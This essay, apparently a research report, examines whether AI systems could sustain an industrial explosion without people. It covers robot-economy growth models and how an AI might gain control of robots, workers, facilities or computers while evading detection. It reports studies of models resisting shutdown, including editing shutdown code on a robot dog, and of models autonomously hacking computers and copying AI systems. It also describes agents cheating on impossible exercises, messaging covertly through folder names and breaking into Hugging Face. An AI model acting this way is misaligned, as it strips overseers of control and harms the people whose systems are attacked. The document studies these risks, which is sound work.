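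In Forethought's second stage, robots replace the manual workers and factories run without people. Many different machines would make parts for other machines, so the whole group would reproduce even though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought thinks the number of robots might at first double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. It estimates this in two ways.

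One method compares the value factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the note prints "billion" for both figures, but the ratio is the same). If all that value could become new factories, their buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to a year or less. The comparison is crude, because much manufacturing output is food, medicine and other goods that can't become part of a factory. It also leaves out the power plants and mines that a new factory relies on.

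The other method calculates how soon a robot could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and Forethought multiplies this by six for a robot that works day and night and matches the best workers. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises this estimate to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry. It then lowers the estimate to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

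Payback time is a poor measure of how fast robots could multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would pay for more robots long before the first ones had earned back their cost, so the number of robots could grow as fast as factories could build them. But adding millions of robots to the labor supply would push wages down, so each new robot would take longer to pay for itself. Forethought's appendix also says at one point that the first doublings would take "a few years", so its one-year figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

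Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Judging from other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. With a first doubling time of one year and three doublings per speed-up, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 6 years

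In theory, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. With one doubling per speed-up it would take two years, and with five it would take ten. Physical limits would stop the growth earlier, but the example shows how much the timing depends on how fast robots get cheaper. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data on that rate.

The third stage is nanotechnology, tiny self-copying machines like those in Yudkowsky's scenario. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The animals are evidence that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but much weaker evidence that anyone could design a machine that does so and can also build a power plant.

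### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder replaces these rough comparisons with a calculation for the whole economy. His method comes from von Neumann, who also worked on self-copying machines. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) dates von Neumann's paper on the fastest possible economic growth to the late 1930s.

Let x be a list of what each industry produces in a year. A is a table of the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment. B is a table of the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per unit of yearly output. If the economy puts everything it makes back into production and grows at a steady rate g, then

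x = Ax + gBx

Ax replaces what production uses up, and gBx is the new equipment needed for growth. Suppose there is only one industry, which uses up 0.4 units of its own product for each unit it makes (A = 0.4) and needs 0.9 units of equipment (B = 0.9). Then

1 = 0.4 + 0.9g, so g = 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 a year

Output doubles in ln 2 / 0.67, or about 1.04 years.

With more than one industry, the equation also determines how much each should produce. Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials and requires 1 unit of machines. Making a unit of machines uses up 0.4 units of materials and requires 0.5 units of machines. The only mix that can grow steadily is two units of machines for every unit of materials. The materials then exactly cover what both industries use up (0.2 + 0.8 = 1). The economy has two units of machines and makes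 two more a year, so g = 1 and output doubles in about eight months.

Binder applies this to the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries. His technical posts use the 398 that the tables list as both an industry and a product. He then adds two industries that together replace all human labour: one makes robot bodies for $30,000 each, and the other runs data centres. The table shows the doubling times in *The AI Industrial Explosion* as he adds one complication after another.

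| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock, with normal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus people consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

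Binder concludes that output could double roughly every year if the economy reinvests everything. With ordinary consumption, each doubling would take two or three years (last row). He argues that competition between companies and countries would keep reinvestment high. Even doubling every three years would be far faster than today's growth, which takes decades to double output.

The current economy grows slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories would have no one to run them. Robots would provide the missing workers. They would also be a small part of the cost, at 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, compared with about 17% for machinery and 20% for construction. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could replace $260,000 of human labour a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy would take much longer to double because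 it would also have to double its steelworks, power plants and buildings.

In Binder's table, the doubling time at today's hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years if robot bodies cost ten times as much and each job needs ten times as much computing. This seems to contradict his essay's claim that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. Binder also assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace over a hundred workers. This assumption is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000.

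### Getting from today's economy to that one

The American economy does not have the right mix of industries for such growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output, and that share would have to grow about sixteenfold. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change, assuming that nobody's consumption falls. Machinery and metals can double within months, because their current output is small compared with what the rest of the economy could put into them. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, taking about four years to double when construction delays are included, and about two more years to double again.

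Binder's model projects about 20 million robots after four years if plants run around the clock, and hundreds of millions after eight. He notes that the early numbers are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. But the two estimates only partly confirm each other, because Binder leaves out the initial wait for the first robot factories.

The amount invested at the start matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, an automated sector that receives 13% of national income each year doubles the size of the economy in about five years. A sector that receives 0.1% takes about twelve, because it starts about seven doublings behind and each doubling takes roughly a year.

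Different production methods could make growth faster still. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling times could fall to between four and eight months. Companies could do without offices and driver's cabs, and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to older methods that need more labour but less equipment. Over the last century, American industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the equipment needed per tonne of steel. With cheap robot labour, a steel mill designed like one from 1947 might be the better investment. Binder is less sure of these gains than of the basic calculation, because several of the estimates use data from small changes in wages or equipment to predict the effects of enormous ones.

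### Construction delays, energy and chips

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and in a fast-growing economy this wait is expensive. If L is the average time in years between making the materials for new equipment and putting the equipment to use, the one-industry equation becomes

1 = A + g × e^(gL) × B

The extra factor e^(gL) accounts for the economy's growth between the time equipment is started and the time it is ready. With A = 0.4 and B = 0.9 as before, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.04 to about 1.35 years, and a two-year delay to about 2.05 years. Binder assumes the average delay is about half the construction time, since many of the materials arrive late in the project. Delays would therefore slow an industrial explosion but not prevent it, unless important plants took many years to build.

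Energy is a more serious constraint. Binder estimates that building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and that burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. If plants run around the clock, his doubling time before delays rises from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power and about 1.5 with solar power and batteries. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who objected that this was not nearly enough.

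The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains why one slow industry can hold back all the others. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting indirect inputs. In the one-industry example, this takes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 years, so the economy can't grow faster than 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 a year. In an economy with many industries, the one that takes longest sets the lowest limit on growth.

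Minerals matter less because mining is about 1% of output. Copper is the most worrying metal, and Binder expects that mining a tonne of it will take two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

Chips could be a bigger problem than the model suggests. One reader argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that companies could start more fabs early to make up for long construction times. But he said he had not studied the question in detail, and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

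The reader's concern seems justified, because a product's share of spending doesn't show how hard it is to make. The world spends little on EUV machines compared with steel, but only one company can build them. Binder's model also treats the American economy as closed. It assumes in effect that American industry can make everything it now imports, and that each import would take the same inputs as the products of the most similar American industry. Because the model assumes closure, it can't provide evidence for it.

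It also assumes that AI can already do every job and control robots as well as people control their bodies, so it can't predict when or whether that will happen. It leaves out tacit knowledge, strikes, wars and laws. The Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) podcast, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". That seems right. Binder does show that the quantity of steel, machinery and power stations needed would not by itself keep growth slow if machines could do all the work.

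### Tasks that resist automation

Binder also considers what happens if machines can do almost everything but not quite. Suppose people still have to do a share h of the work, and everyone whose job disappears moves into the remaining jobs. Output can then grow by a factor of

1 / h

before the economy runs out of workers. If people have to do one task in twenty, h is 0.05 and output can grow twentyfold, which takes a little over four doublings. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then.

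The formula overestimates how easily people can change jobs. If the remaining tasks are spread over thousands of mines, fabs and substations, workers have to move to those sites and learn the tasks. A few scarce skills, such as the tacit knowledge of Taiwan's chip workers, could limit production long before the total number of workers does.

Economic history suggests that the last tasks matter a great deal. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023, even with existing machines improving as they did. Total factor productivity is the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. They explain the loss with "weak links", tasks that limit the whole process however good the machines for other tasks become. Their result doesn't refute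 Binder's, because his economy can grow without higher productivity by building more of the same machines. But it suggests that growth beyond the factor of 1 / h would depend on automating more tasks.

In Cotra and Lee, Lee thinks the last tasks might never disappear. He expects people and specialised robots to remain complements, each making the other more useful, as farmers and combine harvesters do today. If most robots are like this, production could grow enormously and still depend on people in every industry.

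Lee and Binder could both be right for a long time. An industrial explosion can begin while people still do 5% of the work, but AI systems are not self-sufficient if any of that 5% is essential. An economy twenty times as large as today's could still stop soon after its last mechanics died. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to track the share of work that people do in the same factory and see whether it keeps falling or levels off at a few per cent.

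Much depends on whether general-purpose robots can take over the leftover tasks, as Cotra expects. If engineers have to design a new machine for each task, automating the rare ones may never be worth the cost. Binder expects many different machines, including self-driving excavators and robotic arms on wheels. He thinks a capable AI could control all of them, so the design work would be much cheaper than today.

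### What robot-run factories had achieved by late 2026

Robotic arms already help to make other robots, but humanoids have contributed little to production. Agility's RoboFab, the best-documented humanoid factory, makes at most 5% of its target, and the company plans to employ 500 people there. UBTECH has gone somewhat further, using teams of its Walker S humanoids to handle, sort, assemble and inspect parts, though only on trial lines.

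Other companies have announced more ambitious plans. In 2025 Figure and Apptronik said their humanoids would help build more humanoids, and Foxconn planned to use humanoids at a factory in Houston that makes AI servers for Nvidia. There appears to be little or no evidence that humanoids do a large share of the work of building either the robots or the servers.

In China, Global Times reported the industry body's claim that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use, but China Economic Net reported from the same conference that several exhibitors were still working with manufacturers on trial deployments. The second account is more convincing because it comes from the companies themselves, while the industry body has an interest in promoting its members.

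Some robots at the conference did jobs that help keep a power supply running. A Tien Kung 3.0 humanoid checked high-voltage cabinets for faults, and its maker says robots like it already work in several Chinese provinces. The company Robot++ showed machines that climb steel tanks with magnets, grind the coating off the welds and test them for cracks. One of its engineers said the machines finish a large spherical tank in four days, while people need scaffolding and take 15 days to a month.

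## How an AI system could come to command robots and workers

An AI system that could plan repairs and control robots would still need robots to control. Its owners might provide them because automation is profitable. Without its owners' help, the system might hire people, take over robots that belong to others, or work through companies and contractors to build facilities.

### Owners hand over control

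An AI system could come to command robots and workers without tricking anyone, if it did the work well and cheaply enough. Forethought expects the incentives to be huge, because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and because rival states would compete for the military technology it makes possible. It also expects control to pass gradually, with people keeping fewer and fewer tasks until only those where they had a strong advantage were left. This could happen without anyone deciding to make AI systems independent.

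The best-documented trials of such a handover are small shops. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run one in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, and that employees talked Claude into selling goods far below cost. In the second phase, newer models with better tools ran machines in three cities and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI, added as chief executive, helped little and approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

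People still approved the purchases, stocked the shelves and sorted out the mistakes. Both AIs were once ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna much more control, this time over a shop in San Francisco. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the company's founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in an account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to make a profit. Luna orders the stock, sets the prices, keeps the books and plans the shifts. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

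After five months the shop had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). It had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much. Entrepreneur reports a loss of $62,000 after four months, but may have mistaken the money left for the money lost.

The true loss is probably larger than the account shows. By etailment's figures, the shop could have spent at most about $60,000, which is its $20,000 of revenue plus the $40,000 missing from the account. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the AI fees add up to $57,500. That leaves almost nothing for stock and wages, so Andon Labs presumably pays some of the bills separately.

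A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, has done no better. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

These shops are a weak test of whether AI could run a power plant or a factory. A boutique can fail because of its rent or location, and a plant has clearer targets and better measurements. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, also says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Still, an owner seeking a profit would have little reason to copy Luna's arrangement today.

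Owners can also take back control, and Andon Labs has stepped in several times. An AI system that gains control this way therefore commands workers and machines only as long as its owners allow it. Owners might find it much harder to take back control after a decade in which nobody else had learned the work.

### Computers that the owners can't switch off

A system acting against its owners' wishes would first need other computers to run on, which it could rent or break into before copying itself across. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models' success rate on the individual tasks involved rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. A model has to complete all the tasks in a row, and with a 60% chance of success on each of five tasks, it would have about an 8% chance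 of completing them all.

In a later experiment that combined the steps, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put models on a network with vulnerable computers. Each model had to break into one of them and start a working copy of an AI system there, including its weights, supporting software and instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among older models, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none.

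Claude and GPT were copying Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. To copy themselves, they would first have to steal their own weights from the companies that made them. A large Qwen model copied itself in 6 to 19% of attempts, and a smaller one did so in 33%.

Each successful copy could then attack another computer. If a copy makes k attempts and each succeeds with probability p, it produces on average

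R = k × p

new copies. The number of copies grows if R is above 1. At a success rate of 33%, four attempts per copy are enough, while at 6% it takes 17. The growth ends when the copies run out of vulnerable computers with suitable chips, or when defenders remove them faster than they spread.

A model's size also affects how easily it can run unnoticed. The smaller Qwen has 27 billion weights and ran on a single AI chip. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the owner of that many expensive chips is likely to notice that they are in use.

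In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a company's safety team finds in January 2027 that a new model could probably hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. Air and colleagues' results, from May 2026, suggest that real models are close to matching the first two abilities. Their experiment is much weaker evidence about evading detection, because copying a model onto a vulnerable computer is easier than keeping it there for months while the computer's owner looks for it.

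### Hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and agents find them through a software interface, assign a task and pay in stablecoins, digital currencies usually tied to the dollar. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent could do much the same through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork.

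RentAHuman has many workers but little paid work. Its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *RentAHuman*, claims 500,000 users within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public tasks on 20 February, with a median payment of $25. Some tasks were open to hundreds of workers, so there were 12,049 places in total, of which requesters had filled at most 2.4%. One of the researchers completed a small task and received nothing. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports the same experience.

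It is also unclear how many of the customers are AI agents. About a third of the 303 tasks arrived through channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot's outer shell, gave exact dimensions, and explained, "I need a body." Thirty-one people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar think the technical detail and the speed of the account's posts fit an AI author, but they can't rule out a person, and the post could have been a joke.

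*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks from late May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Site records attributed 72 of them to an agent or bot, all but one on RentAHuman. Three-quarters of those 72 involved physical action, compared with 45% of the tasks from customers labeled human. The difference may come from a few users, since the 72 tasks appeared under only 20 names and 30 of the tasks were research fieldwork. Two competing sites had almost no tasks.

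Tasks with an agent or bot label also asked for photographs as proof more often than tasks without one (57% compared with 35%). An AI system without a body depends on such evidence because it can't inspect the work itself. A photograph can show that someone fitted a new pump, but not that the bolts are tight.

Machinery needs skilled people who come back every day, so Andon Labs' shops are better evidence than a site for errands. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the AI advertised the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers by itself. In San Francisco, though, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay, so the workers there may be trusting the company rather than Luna.

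Luna has been a poor manager in ways that would matter more in a power station. It approved every request for time off, even when the shop then had to close for lack of staff. It let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. It dismissed one worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident website, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Kaia Rivera, an employee, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

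Better models may well fix these faults, but the wages would remain. If n people each earn w a year, the cost is

C = n × w

Forethought uses a figure of $40,000 a year for an American manual worker. At that rate, the 300 staff of a large data centre would cost $12 million a year. Ten million people, the low end of Cotra's guess for how many sustain today's AI systems, would cost $400 billion a year. An AI system might raise the first sum through fraud or honest online work, but it would need to control a large part of an economy to raise the second. It could save some of the wages by persuading people to volunteer for its cause, but they would still need food and housing.

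Hiring also requires a legal identity. Pohoryles (2026), in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Mona could not obtain BankID, the electronic ID it needed in Sweden to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. A human accomplice could sign instead, but could then report the system or demand more money.

The other workers might never learn whom they were working for. In February, RentAHuman's records listed a human as the requester for 300 of the 303 tasks, including every task that arrived through the software channels. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that such hiring spreads responsibility along a chain, from the person who gave the agent its task to the worker who carries it out. This would make it easier to assemble a workforce in which each person does something harmless, but keeping that workforce together for years, as maintenance requires,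 would be harder.

### Taking over robots already in use

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from hostile control. The attacker could be a criminal, a terrorist group or a state, and the paper also mentions a rogue AI.

Their concern is that anyone who controls a robot's software also controls its movements. If many robots share a weakness, an attacker who finds it could give orders to all of them, and a robot with a powerful onboard computer could carry out those orders without further guidance. Security researchers have found serious flaws in several kinds of commercial robots, from vacuum cleaners to humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues think established security practices could contain the risk in most settings if manufacturers applied them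 properly.

They worry most about robots that combine a very capable AI with mobility, skilful hands and on-board computing. Few robots came close to this in late 2026. Nearly all the robots in Epoch AI's count for 2025 were drones or wheeled machines such as vacuum cleaners, and most robotic arms are bolted to the floor. Even an AI system that seized every robot on Earth would have very few machines able to change a pump.

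RAND's scenarios are mostly about damage, such as blocked roads, assaults and attacks on fuel tanks. Hijacked robots are much better suited to causing damage than to maintenance. An attack can be over in hours, before anyone regains control, but maintenance goes on for years, which would give the owners time to cut the power, restore the software or stop repairing the robots. An AI system could threaten damage to make people cooperate, but it would then depend on those people as well as on the robots.

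The owners' advantage could shrink as robots take over more work. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had replaced many repair workers, trained people might be scarce when a country needed them to rebuild after an attack. For the same reason, a country whose power stations relied on robots might hesitate to switch off a hijacked fleet.

### Having new facilities built

An AI system could order its own robots, which nobody else would control. It might hire one company to buy land for a plant, another to put up the building, and a third to supply the machines. None of them would need to know that the customer was an AI or what the plant was for.

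In *AI 2027*, very capable AI systems get new factories openly. The United States and China are competing, and later in the story both governments set up special zones where robot factories can be built without the usual red tape. People build the factories for the economic and military benefits. This is another version of owners handing over control, with governments among the owners.

A secret version would face more obstacles. A plant needs a legal owner, finance, building permits, engineers and usually a grid connection. Even Luna's shop needed people to arrange the lease. The later discussion of ownership rules covers whether the law should let an AI system own a company, or run one without human directors.

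Scale is another problem. A new chip factory costs at least $20 billion, 200,000 times as much as Andon Labs gave Luna. A workshop that assembled repair robots would be far cheaper, but it would have to buy its chips and precision gears from human suppliers, who could stop delivering. Construction would also take months at best, and inspectors, neighbours and builders could see the site throughout.

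No AI system had built anything of this kind by late 2026. One of the nearest examples, the $90 robot shell on RentAHuman, was an order for a design, not a working machine.

### How the routes compare

The table sets out rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| How the system gains control | Visibility | Cost to the system | People who must cooperate | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
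| Owners hand it over | Fully visible, but each step looks like ordinary business | Little or nothing, since the owners pay | Owners, managers and the remaining workers | AI-run businesses lose money, and owners can take control back |
| It hires people | Many small payments and messages | About $12 million a year for 300 American workers | From one for an errand to millions for a supply chain | Legal identity and unreliable management |
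| It takes over robots | Low at first, obvious once the robots act | Low | None at first, but soon those who charge and repair the robots | Very few robots can do repairs |
| It has facilities built | High, with a building site and large deliveries | From millions to tens of billions of dollars | Hundreds or thousands of builders, suppliers and officials | Money, legal ownership and construction time |

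Secret projects leave traces. Banks check their customers' identities and record payments, planning offices keep permits, and transport companies know what they delivered and where. Each record may look normal by itself, but a large project creates a great many of them. Suppose that each transaction has a small chance d of making someone report it, independently of the others. The chance that n transactions all pass without a report is

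(1 − d)^n

If d is one in a thousand, a project with 100 transactions has about a 90% chance of going unreported. The chance falls to 37% with 1,000 transactions and to about one in 22,000 with 10,000. So an errand or a single hacked server could stay hidden, but a factory probably could not. The formula overstates the chance of discovery if a system learns which transactions cause suspicion and avoids them. It also does not account for whether anyone would act on a report.

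Hiring, hijacking and building would probably work better in combination. A few hired people could repair stolen robots, for example, or sign for a building. But a system that already managed power stations and robot factories for satisfied owners would have much less need for these methods. This makes handing over control the most plausible route, as does the fact that the people best placed to stop it would be making money from it. Banks, planning offices and transport companies would have complete records, but these would be of little help in detecting the problem, because every record would show a legal purchase that the owners had approved.

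## Whether an AI system would seek independence, and whether needing people restrains it

If owners hand over control, machines could become independent of people without any AI system aiming for it. A system that did aim for independence would be more dangerous, since it might act against its owners. People disagree about whether a system would aim for independence, and about whether needing human workers would hold it back.

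### Why almost any goal could be a reason to keep running

The standard argument is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A "goal" here is an outcome that a system's actions steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything. Even a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. The argument comes from papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) restates it. Bostrom expected many systems to "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

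The same reasoning applies to resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that only calculates digits of π. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to acquire them without limit and to remove anything that threatens them. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

Tarsney tests the idea on an imaginary system that has random final goals and always picks the option with the best expected result. A small example shows why such a system would usually stay on. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, a running system can bring about any of them, and shutdown always leads to the third. If each outcome is equally likely to be the system's favourite, staying on is better two times out of three. The rest of the time staying on costs nothing, because the system can still choose the third outcome. With n outcomes besides the one that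 shutdown leads to, the chance that staying on is better is

n / (n + 1)

This works because a running system has every option it would have if shut down, and more. Tarsney proves that options can't always be ranked like this without knowing the system's goals. Independence from people seems to be such a case. A system that people maintain gets new chips and skilled repairs, but its owners can stop it. One that maintained itself would be free of its owners but might have to make do with slow chips and clumsy robots. Which is better depends on the system's goals, at least until machines can do everything people do for it. However, Tarsney finds that the argument can be used to predict more about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power.

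### Why a system might not have this aim

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that AI systems would therefore pursue it regardless of the consequences. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could have several goals too. Anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that the system cared so little about people that it would let them lose all their power to gain power itself.

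Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. Tarsney argues that before deploying a capable system, developers would find it hard to be very confident that training had removed a dangerous tendency.

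A 2023 mathematical result by Krakovna and Kramar suggests that trained systems would often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to its main assumption, that a system is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that fits its training. On this assumption, a system that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes might still steal an albino snake, because it had never encountered one. Real models generalise much better than that. Thorstad adds that a system that cares about the consequences of its actions should take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on could do harm.

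Developers might also train AI systems not to seek independence. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded simple agents for collecting coins on a grid but trained them to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Agents that could extend their run by pressing a button did so about half the time, even when a longer run meant more coins. A system trained like this would have little reason to build power stations to prolong its operation. Thorstad points out that it would also be less useful, because it would sometimes stop when continuing would do more good. Nobody has shown that the method would work for a system capable of running a power station.

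A system also has more reason to seek independence if its plans are long. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that people shut a system down. A task that takes one year has a 95% chance of being finished, and one that takes 50 years has about an 8% chance (0.95^50). A system with a one-year task would gain very little from spending decades building its own mines and chip factories. For now, the most practical way for any system to keep running is to stay useful to the people who pay for its electricity.

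### What happens when someone tries to switch a model off

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments. Thorstad describes a version by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of trials.

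An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it to put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not tell which took priority. The team rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

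| What the model knew | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate for that set-up is probably below 0.3%. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini. But some models may have treated the test as a game. In a third of the cases where Gemini did not comply in the original set-up, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

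One commenter on the post replied that instrumental convergence predicts these results. On this view, a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths is avoiding shutdown for the sake of another goal, and its response to clearer instructions shows only that following instructions currently matters more to it. One of the investigators answered that a narrow conflict of this kind gives no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both points seem right. The experiments give little sign that models value survival for its own sake, but they do show that an ordinary task can be enough to make a model interfere with its own shutdown.

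A language model has also resisted shutdown while controlling a robot. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw someone press the button, it prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by changing the code behind the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the real robot could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Editing the code also involved no physical skill, and a switch that cut the battery's power directly would have stopped the robot anyway.

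Newer models comply with requests to stop far more often when they can check who is asking. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven recent models what to do next. They ran 63,000 tests across the seven models, using six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

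Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the same tasks rose to 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. But distrusting stop requests can be sensible. When the researchers hid fake ones in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none. If an AI system ran a power station and obeyed every message that said "stop", an attacker could cause a blackout.

On the tasks where non-compliance was highest, the agent called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. A wish to survive was not among the main categories of explanation. Low rates of non-compliance matter more when there are many agents. If 10,000 agents received a stop request and 0.8% ignored it, 80 would still be running.

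### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

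Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents that were stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they could create folders in a shared software store and used the folder names to send messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 took part in the attack.

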